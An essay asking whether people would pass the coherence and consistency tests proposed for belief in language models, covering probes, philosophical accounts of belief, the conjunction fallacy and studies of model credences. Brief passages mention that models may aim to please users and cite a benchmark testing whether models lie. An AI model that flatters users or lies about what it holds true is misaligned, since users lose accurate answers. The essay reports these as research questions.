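# Would people pass the tests of belief set for language models?

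## What belief is and how it is tested in language models

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and it normally affects what the believer says, infers and does. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have either. Some of them have proposed tests that require a model's answers to follow the rules of logic and probability, stay the same when a question is reworded, connect with the rest of what the model knows, and guide what it does. People fail versions of all these tests, but hardly anyone concludes that people have no beliefs.

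Suppose a woman says there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. A friend offers her a bet in which he pays her ten dollars if it rains and she pays him ten if it stays dry. At a credence of 0.6, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 dollars to her on average, but she turns it down. Suppose a language model is given the same question and bet, and also answers 60% and declines. Most people will look for the woman's reason, such as a dislike of risk or of betting with friends, while many will say the model's answer didn't express a belief at all.

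The woman is invented, but the model paired with her behaves much like those researchers have studied. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the choices they make, and finds that the two can be inconsistent. In weaker models, the probability at which the model switches from one action to another changes with how the decision is framed, even when the framings should be equivalent. This effect largely disappears in the strongest models. The study also acknowledges that odd betting behaviour could be due to risk aversion, the same explanation used to excuse the woman's behaviour.

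### Prompts, sampling, fine-tuning and probes

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of simple calculating units joined by connections with numerical weights. Its input, the prompt, contains the user's question, the conversation so far and often standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. The network splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a long list of numbers and reworks those numbers through many layers, so that the numbers for later tokens include information from earlier ones. The output is a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, a step called sampling, adds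 it to the prompt and runs the network again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Engineers set the weights in two phases. In pre-training, they feed the network the start of a passage, compare its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly so that this word would score higher next time. After trillions of words, the model can continue text fluently but is bad at following instructions. In fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen material, such as sample conversations and answers ranked by human raters, to make it more likely to give the kind of answer raters like. After that, the weights stay fixed, or nearly so, while people use the model. A standard model can pick up new information within a conversation but carries nothing over to the next.

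Language models are trained to predict text, and keeping track of what is true might be a good way to do that. Whether models do so is a matter for experiment. Some critics argue that because models were built to predict words, they do nothing else and so can't believe anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this argument the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution, which selected people's ancestors for reproductive success and, as a by-product, produced people who track the truth in some domains some of the time.

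Such experiments usually use probes. As a model processes a sentence, its units take on values called activations, which researchers can record. A probe is a second, much smaller model that predicts some fact from these activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a well-known success in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using the model's activations, their probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

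So the model's activations contained the information, but the model might not have used it. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered them to flip a square on the board, the model's next move changed to fit the new position.

### Three accounts of belief

What a probe could reveal about belief depends on what belief is. For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, to believe that it will rain is to have an internal state that represents rain and causes inferences and actions in the right way. A representationalist will ask whether anything inside the woman or the model represents a 60% chance of rain, and whether that representation helped cause the refusal. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal states that represent the world, but are less sure that these states affect behaviour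 consistently enough across prompts to be beliefs. They expect the question to become easier to answer on this account than on interpretivism, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

Dispositionalists can define belief without describing what goes on inside the believer. For them a belief is a bundle of tendencies. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will say so if asked, hurry at ten to, and be surprised to find it open at seven. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. The refused bet then shows that one of many tendencies is missing, and how much that matters depends on how many of the others are present. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is close to this view when he writes that "the very idea of belief is bound up with behaviour".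 He points out that a bare language model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A chatbot does something, so the word "belief" fits it better, though still with caveats, and the fit improves as the systems get more sophisticated.

According to interpretivism, a view held by Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has the beliefs that best explain and predict its behaviour. The interpreter considers all of the system's behaviour and can adjust one attribution to compensate for a change in another. For example, a credence of 0.6 with a dislike of risk can explain a refused bet, and so can a credence of 0.4 without one. Further choices would show which explanation is better. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software, have strengthened the interpretivist case for belief in language models. They break a goal into steps, write and test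 programs, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the state of the code. Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agent's goals come from the user's prompt and that each session starts from a blank slate.

They think instability may be the most serious threat, because a slight change in a question can change a model's behaviour a lot. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, stays constant, and the model changes what it says without changing what it believes. If models aim to please, though, their answers are poor evidence of their beliefs, which undermines any test that relies on those answers.

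In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that Paris is in France if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating what his term means and doesn't claim that this is what belief consists in. He admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the vacuum cleaner passage and objects that an instruction to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs at once, and that anything so easy to invert is a prediction for one context and hardly a psychological state. The objection is a fair warning about how much the term explains, but the term still serves its purpose, which is to let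 researchers discuss what a chatbot treats as true before they agree on what a mind is.

### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Researchers who want to know a person's credence can offer payments that reward honesty. Under one standard scheme, the Brier score, the person announces a credence *x* and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real credence is 0.6 expects to earn 76 cents on average by announcing 0.6, but only 67 cents by announcing 0.9. The expected payment is always highest when the announced credence equals the real one, so anyone who wants the most money on average should tell the truth.

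A language model can't collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Partly for this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look inside the model instead. Their other reason was that models do so little. In 2024 they wrote that language models do no long-term planning. Coding agents have weakened that reason, but the problem with payment remains.

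They set out four requirements for an internal representation, as a probe or some similar tool decodes it, to count as belief-like. One is accuracy. When the model processes "Paris is the capital of France", the state should decode as true, and so should the states for most other true claims that the model has had every chance to pick up. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well, and a state that is mostly wrong explains nothing of the kind. The requirement covers settled questions only. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is no use as a test item, because nobody can mark the answer. (Davidson and David Lewis made a related assumption about people, the principle of charity.)

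Coherence is agreement with logic, or with the rules of probability if the states are credences. If a representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and credences in the two should add up to 1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same scene, so they should get the same result. A measurement method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences in "even" and "odd" still have to sum to 1.

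Uniformity means that one way of decoding truth works across topics. A representation falls short if a probe can read off truth for sentences about cities but is useless for sentences about the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, meant to help whoever is doing the measuring. They allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth to read. They had weak evidence that models are like that. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found cases in which the direction in the activations that separates true from false differed between positive and negated statements about the same cities.

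Use is the requirement that the model relies on the state in working out what to say. For example, a model asked to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to carry into the rain might pick the umbrella. If a researcher then shifted its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model picked the newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it had been using the state as a belief. This example is invented, but Marks and Tegmark carried out real interventions of this type, altering the states that seemed to encode truth and checking the effect on the model's true-or-false judgments.

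A representation can meet each of the four criteria to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein say they don't expect perfect coherence from models. They add that people don't seem to be perfectly coherent either, only coherent enough for theories of belief to be worth applying to them. They don't specify how much coherence is enough.

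The requirements apply to internal states measured with a probe, whereas psychologists mostly test people through their answers and choices. Comparing people with models therefore requires behavioural versions of the requirements. Researchers who study models have already begun to apply them to behaviour. For example, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the four requirements as a reason not to base a claim about a model's beliefs on a single verbal report.

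### When the instrument is at fault

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell presented probes that sorted true sentences from false ones with impressive accuracy. Their sentences were all affirmative, such as "Penguins can fly", with no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy fell even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. This is an early result about early probes, but Millière and Buckner still cite it as a sign that such probes were detecting some surface feature correlated with truth.

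The drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model holds inconsistent beliefs, such as that penguins can't fly and that they can. Training pushes a probe to match the labels on its training sentences, using whatever feature of the activations predicts them. Suppose that feature is whether a sentence is a simple positive statement of the kind found on Wikipedia. The probe could then do well on its training sentences but misclassify "Paris is not the capital of Spain", which is true but unlikely to appear in an encyclopedia. Its accuracy would drop whether the model had a consistent state for truth elsewhere in its activations or no such state at all. To attribute the inconsistency to the model, a researcher would first have to show that the probe was measuring the state the model uses.

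A probe can also succeed without finding a model's beliefs. Collin Burns and colleagues built probes that searched directly for coherence, but Herrmann and Levinstein object that many things besides the model's own beliefs are coherent, such as what most Westerners believe.

Measuring credences without a probe has similar problems. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that all three common methods are unreliable. If you ask a model how confident it is, the number it gives depends partly on chance, because its answers are sampled. If you ask many times and count how often the same answer recurs, the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The model's next-token probabilities apply to words, and there is no agreed way to convert them into a credence in a claim. A person's report of being 60% confident is also a measurement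 that can go wrong, and psychologists have spent decades studying how.

Accuracy about plain matters is something ordinary people manage well enough. The other tests, in their behavioural form, each face at least one awkward finding about people:

- obeying the rules of probability: the conjunction fallacy
- believing what follows from one's beliefs: consequences that people fail to draw
- integration, or combining a belief with others across topics and tasks: knowledge in separate compartments
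- invariance, or giving the same answer to two descriptions of one question: framing effects
- having the opinion before the question comes: survey answers made up on the spot
- reporting one's own choices and reasons correctly: choice blindness
- keeping an answer when others disagree: conformity
- guiding action: delusions on which people do not act

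## The argument from human inconsistency

Each of these findings gives a defender of belief in language models the same reply. If a chatbot's probabilities don't add up, neither do most people's, and people have beliefs. The general form of this reply is the parity argument. It works for any standard S that a critic might set, such as obeying the rules of probability:

1. Nothing has beliefs unless it meets S.
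2. People often fail S.
3. People have beliefs.
4. So a system can have beliefs without meeting S, and the opening claim is false.
5. So a language model's failure to meet S does not show that it lacks beliefs.

The parity argument removes one objection to the claim that models have beliefs, but it gives no evidence that they do. The same argument applies to a coin that answers "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. The coin will contradict itself within a few questions, but those contradictions don't show that it lacks beliefs. It lacks them for other reasons.

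In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) reconstructs an exchange she overheard. When a speaker presenting a study of medical decisions by language models uses the word "beliefs", someone objects that models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker answers that people's beliefs aren't clearly consistent either, since what people report depends on how researchers ask and doesn't always explain what they decide. The reply is, "But people can believe things. Models are just patterns of activation." The speaker then replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", then "pseudo-probability vectors", before running out of time.

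The speaker has given the parity argument, and the objector hasn't answered it. One of its premises is that people can believe things. The objector's doubt really rests on what models are made of, which no coherence test measures, so someone with that doubt could drop the tests without weakening the objection. Another listener does raise coherence, suggesting that the model's numbers may not behave like real probabilities. The speaker has a relevant reply to this, because the numbers people give often don't either. In the comments, Hullman adds that she isn't recommending casual use of the word "belief". The speaker could not easily avoid it, since "belief distribution" is the conventional name in decision theory for the probabilities an agent reports.

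### Why belief seemed to require coherence

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or opinions. Suppose the speaker assents to a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence might mean that it is raining, which she correctly believes, or that the sky is clear, which she wrongly believes every time it rains. Her behaviour fits both readings, and the interpreter can choose between them only by assuming that she is mostly right about the weather. The principle of charity extends this assumption to other people's beliefs in general, treating them as largely true and consistent. Without it, an interpreter cannot understand a speaker well enough to identify her mistakes.

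Davidson also held that a belief gets its content from the beliefs around it. If a man denies that rain is wet, that it falls and that it comes from clouds, it is no longer clear that his beliefs are about rain. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* opens with Davidson's remark that making sense of others "requires us to find a great deal of reason and truth in them".

David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man could settle what he believes and wants. A man who walks to the fridge may want a beer and think there is one inside, or he may want to avoid beer and think it is all in the cellar. Endlessly many pairs of beliefs and desires fit the walk. Lewis narrowed them down by requiring that the beliefs and desires give the man good reason for what he does, and that they be roughly the ones someone with his evidence and upbringing ought to have. He took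 these requirements to be part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so the words don't apply to someone if no set of beliefs and desires comes close to meeting them.

Wilder, who co-wrote *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, makes a similar point about models in a blog post. He argues that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so talk of belief is useless without some standard of what a rational agent would believe. He grants that people don't fully meet such a standard either.

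*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) is mainly about prediction. When a chess computer is too complicated to predict from its program, its opponent does best to ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and he applied it to animals too. If a mouse can see a cat to the left and cheese to the right, we credit it with two beliefs: that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. We then predict that it will go right. But the prediction works only if the mouse puts the two beliefs together. If it might not, we can't rule out that it will do "something utterly stupid", and ascribing the beliefs doesn't help us predict its behavior.

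Dennett accepted that any actual system will miss some logical truths and may follow some invalid rules. If a creature reasoned correctly about food but not about predators, we could write separate rules for each subject. But each such addition makes prediction more cumbersome, and eventually we stop talking about beliefs and predict the creature's behavior from how we know it is built. So Dennett's argument, like Davidson's, supports a requirement of considerable coherence, but not of complete consistency.

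### Stich on irrational believers

Dennett was sometimes stricter. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) quotes a 1978 passage about people who contradict themselves, in which Dennett concludes that "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Stich thought this was wrong, and one of his examples was an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird.

The experimenters showed people four cards, each with one half masked. The visible halves showed a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. The experimenters asked which masks had to be removed to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right could break the rule, so those were the two to unmask. In one group of 128 university students,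 five chose correctly. Some people who had asked to see only the card with a circle on the left then removed both of the crucial masks and found a circle under each. Many of them agreed that the card with no circle on the right refuted the rule, but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it.

Stich says that some of these people clearly believe their wrong answer. They understand the problem and defend their choice vigorously, and he sees nothing unstable in describing them that way. He proposes that when we ascribe beliefs to someone, we presuppose that they are relevantly similar to us. Ascription therefore breaks down only when we can't imagine making the mistake ourselves, which is why a blatant contradiction suggests that we have misunderstood someone. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) had similarly argued that an interpreter may have good reason to translate a person's words as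 contradictory or absurd.

If Stich is right, people can fail these tests and still have beliefs. But his account supports ascribing beliefs to a language model only to the extent that its mistakes resemble ours. A model that rarely erred could still be hard to describe as a believer if its errors were ones no person would make. Dennett, by contrast, thought we could ascribe beliefs to creatures on another planet who shared none of our foibles, provided they were rational enough for us to predict their behavior. On his view, a strange mistake matters only if it interferes with prediction.

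Others defended the link between belief and rationality by denying that people are irrational. Stich attributes to Dennett the argument that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, and who therefore form them rationally. Stich answers with the example of a toad that learns from a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede but keeps swallowing airgun pellets rolled past it until it is full. A habit that served the toad's ancestors well can fail badly in a new setting.

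L. Jonathan Cohen argued that people have a sound underlying competence for reasoning, and that their errors are failures of performance, like slips of the tongue. He thought human intuitions can't be systematically wrong because our standards of good reasoning come from them. Stich replied that people probably differ in how they reason, as they do in grammar, and that a stupid inference is still stupid even if it follows from the reasoner's own rules. In practice, we correct people by the standards of experts.

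### Requiring only some coherence

A critic of the claim that models have beliefs can accept much of this and still treat coherence as a constitutive condition, something a state must satisfy to be a belief at all, by requiring less coherence. People break the rules in some experiments but follow them well enough through most of an ordinary day. If S is "coherent enough", it is false that people often fail S, and the parity argument loses a premise it needs.

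*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* shows how one might measure whether a model is consistent enough to have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that the contradictions critics cite against models also occur in people. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision. They estimated a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers, then used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

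The study had no human participants, so it can't show that people would score higher. A critic who says that people are coherent enough to have beliefs and models aren't needs scores for both on the same scale. The critic also has to set a threshold and accept that any model that meets it is coherent enough to have beliefs. Christopher Cherniak tried to set such a threshold by proposing that a believer must draw some of the inferences open to it but need not draw all of them.

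### Coherence as a rational norm

A believer ought to meet a rational norm, but can break it and still be a believer. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, treat coherence as such a norm. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational. A toaster is what they call arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it, so it can't break them. We can't tell from counting a model's contradictions whether it is more like the person or the toaster, because we first need to know whether it has beliefs to which the norms apply.

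For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a model's internal states are beliefs depends on what those states are for. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, their purpose before fine-tuning is to help predict the training text, and a false but simple picture of the world might serve that purpose better than a true one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such states aren't beliefs. Fine-tuning can change their purpose. If human raters reward true answers, truth becomes part of what the states are for, and they may then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a possible gap in this argument, since raters can reward only what they think is true.

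A system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. For credences, the authors use a result that James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, which add up to 1.2. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by summing the squared errors. If it rains, the total is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34, and if it stays dry, it is 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given totals of 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce showed that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey the rules and are more accurate in every possible case. The argument applies to anything that aims at accuracy, whether a person or a model.

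The proposed definition of a model's credence in a claim is based on its possible replies when asked whether the claim is true. The credence is the total probability of replies that amount to "yes", divided by the total for replies that amount to either "yes" or "no". If "yes" gets 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and evasive replies get the rest, the credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credence in the opposite claim to be 0.25, so a model can have credences and still violate the norm of coherence.

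Even when the norm applies, a contradiction in a model's answers is hard to interpret. The model may be failing to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may have accurately learned text that contradicts itself. People learn from a world without contradictions, which is one reason the same failure could mean something different in a model. The authors think that separating the two explanations will require training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

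Contradictions can arise even if every author in the training text is consistent. Suppose one author accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Most accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A model that picked up the majority view on each claim would contradict itself. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* describes experiments in which models formed their initial judgments by aggregating the views in their training texts. When the models wrote out what followed from their own judgments and trained on the result, the inconsistencies shrank substantially but didn't all disappear.

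Anyone who treats coherence as a norm has accepted the conclusion of the parity argument, because a believer, human or not, can break a norm and still be a believer. They then need another account of what makes a state a belief. Hofweber and colleagues propose that beliefs aim at truth, but a critic can reply that fine-tuning doesn't give models that aim, and evidence of human inconsistency doesn't answer this objection.

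### Coherence as evidence

Coherence can also serve as an evidential test, which makes it more or less likely that a belief is present but doesn't define belief. Similarly, a cough is evidence of a cold, though many people with colds don't cough.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie. To call an answer a lie, researchers need some idea of what the model believes, so they check whether its answers stay consistent across related questions. Larger models pass these checks more often, which could be because they have firmer beliefs or because they are just better at imitating consistent speakers.

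If coherence is evidence of belief, a failure can count against belief even though believers sometimes fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that believers pass a test 70% of the time and non-believers 20%, and that a researcher initially thinks a model is as likely to have beliefs as to lack them. After one failure, the probability that it has beliefs drops to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. If believers instead pass only 25% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 48%. The human findings are useful here because they give the pass rate for one kind of believer.

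The other rate, how often a system with a chatbot's fluency but no beliefs passes the test, is much harder to find because there is no agreed example of such a system. Anyone who uses coherence as evidence of belief still has to estimate that rate. They must also count each human failure as slight evidence against human belief, though the other evidence that people have beliefs is so strong that this makes no practical difference.

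### Denying that people have beliefs

The parity argument also fails if people have no beliefs. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory about the causes of behaviour, and a poor one. He said it had barely improved since the ancient Greeks and explained almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things. This view is called eliminativism. One reader of Hullman's dialogue points out that the replacement still hasn't happened. In another comment on the page, a reader reverses the parity argument, granting that chatbots lack beliefs and adding that "arguably, humans don't have beliefs either".

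Eliminativism is an awkward position for a critic who wants to set people above models, because if nobody has beliefs, people lack them just as models do. Eliminativists also need another way to do what we now do by talking about beliefs, such as explaining why a man who thinks the shop shuts at six starts hurrying at ten to six. Churchland's reasons for eliminativism had little to do with failed coherence tests, so they would stand even if people passed every test.

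A milder version denies people beliefs only on the matters where they fail. Wason's subjects would then have no belief about which cards they needed to see, though they would have many others about the cards in front of them. This is hard to accept, because they chose cards and argued for their choice, which is much of what such a belief would lead them to do. The milder version also gives a critic only a limited case against models. A model that contradicted itself about the chance of rain would count as having no beliefs about the rain, but it could still have beliefs about the capital of France.

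## Probability judgments that break the rules

People readily break one of the simplest rules of probability, the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). A and B can't be more likely to happen together than A is to happen at all, because A happens whenever both do.

Anyone who gives "A and B" a higher credence than A, and bets by those credences, will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a man might have a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be both rainy and windy, but only 0.3 that it will be rainy. He values a ticket that pays one dollar if a claim is true at his credence in the claim, so he will buy a ticket on "rainy and windy" for 50 cents and sell one on "rainy" for 30 cents, which leaves him 20 cents down. If tomorrow is rainy and windy, he collects a dollar and pays out a dollar, so he still loses 20 cents. If it is dry, neither ticket pays and he loses the same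 amount. If it is rainy but not windy, he pays out a dollar, collects nothing and loses $1.20.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are safe from every Dutch book exactly when they obey the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this result to language models. The size of the guaranteed loss also measures how incoherent the credences are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this idea to 2002 work by Schervish and colleagues. By that measure, a credence of 0.31 in "rainy and windy" would have been a much smaller fault than 0.5.

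### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and nearly nine in ten ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, 85% made the same error.

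In case the respondents hadn't noticed the two statements among the other six, Tversky and Kahneman showed 142 students only those two. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. When asked which statement they would rather bet on to win ten dollars, 56% still chose her. Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. Their explanation was that people judge by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and a break in relations is easier to picture with an invasion to cause it.

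Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible". Listeners expect the description of Linda's student days to be relevant to the question. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description is irrelevant, because the answer follows from the form of the two statements. So listeners choose a meaning that makes the description relevant, and on that meaning their answer may be right. The betting version suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because some people still preferred the worse bet when they didn't have to interpret the word "probable". But fewer people made the error there, so the meaning of the word may explain part of the effect.

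Gigerenzer also argued that people reason better about counts than about the probability of a single event. Klaus Fiedler had reported in 1988 that 91% of respondents broke the rule when ranking the statements about Linda, but only 22% did when asked how many of 100 people like her would fit each one. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar drop in their own study. When they asked for percentages, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one, compared with 25% when they asked for numbers out of 100 men.

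Hertwig and Kahneman then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the tests together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so he proposed clearer wordings, such as "bank tellers who are active feminists". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, reported that asking for counts alone did not remove the error, whatever the wording. When they also removed the other items on the list, the error disappeared with Hertwig's wordings. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what this meant, but both assumed that the respondents had beliefs about Linda.

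### Coherent credences behind incoherent reports

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people's credences might be coherent even when their reports aren't. Suppose a person judges how likely rain is by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones, but misreads each memory with probability d. If a proportion p of the days were rainy, then on average she correctly counts a proportion p(1 − d) of the days as rainy and mistakenly adds a proportion (1 − p)d that were dry. Her average report is the sum of these, (1 − 2d)p + d. This noise pulls her average report towards 0.5.

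Suppose d is 0.1, A is rain and B is wind:

| Claim | Coherent credence | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A and not B | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.66 |

In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. The average reports also give 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. Each report contains an extra d, but the d's cancel because two reports are added and two are subtracted. P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero, but the reports give 0.26 + 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.10. Two reports are added and only one is subtracted, so one d is left over.

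Human answers fit this pattern. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths) summarises experiments in which identities with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average about zero when calculated from people's judgments. Identities with one extra added term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as high. If a person's credences were unrelated to each other, there would be no reason to expect such regular errors.

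Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explained the pattern without assuming any misreading. They proposed that a person imagines a few cases and counts how many fit the claim. Because a few cases are a poor guide, she combines the count with a prior expectation, as though she had seen some further cases of each kind. If three of her eight imagined cases fit, and she adds one that fits and one that doesn't, she reports (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.4. With N imagined cases and β added on each side, the average report is again (1 − 2d)p + d, where d = β / (N + 2β), which is 0.1 in this example. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater regard the pull towards 0.5 as a sensible correction for a small sample, whereas Costello and Watts treat it as an error.

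Both accounts have more trouble explaining the Linda problem. Individual reports vary around their average, so a report for "A and B" will sometimes be higher than one for "A" when the two credences are close. But with the same d for both claims, the average report for "A and B" can't be higher than the average for "A", so it is hard to see how 85% of people could get the order wrong. Costello and Watts therefore allowed more noise for conjunctions. Suppose a student's credence that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05 and her credence in the conjunction is 0.04. A d of 0.1 gives an average report of 0.14 for the first, and a d of 0.2 gives about 0.22 for the second. The order is now wrong on average, but only with the extra assumption that conjunctions are noisier.

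The identities are also weaker evidence of coherence than they seem. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same ordering, with zero for the balanced identities and 0.5 for those with one extra plus. That person might have no opinion about rain. But people's answers also vary sensibly with the event, and their deviations are well below 0.5, which suggests that their credences are coherent.

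If the noise account is right, the parity argument needs restating, because its premise that people often fail the test is true of the probabilities they report but may be false of their credences. A critic could then require every believer to have coherent credences and still count people as believers, but would also have to allow that a model whose reports are incoherent might have coherent credences.

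### The same identities in language models

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths gave the human test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of LLaMA-2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, and told the models to reply with only a number. All four models showed the human pattern, deviating more when there were more extra pluses. As with people, their repeated answers to the same question varied most when they averaged near 0.5. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

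Zhu and Griffiths favoured the sampling account for models, because other researchers had argued that next-word prediction involves a kind of implicit Bayesian inference. They conceded that the answers fitted the noise account equally well. A third possibility is that the probabilities models report are skewed toward numbers that are common in text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.

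More recent results fit the noise account less well. If noise only pulls reports towards 50%, the average reports for a claim and its negation still add up to 100%. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios and asked for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100%, by between 4 and 17 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they fell short by about 5 and 8 points. The error disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate. Cho and Koshiyama did not test people, so nobody knows how people would do on these scenarios.

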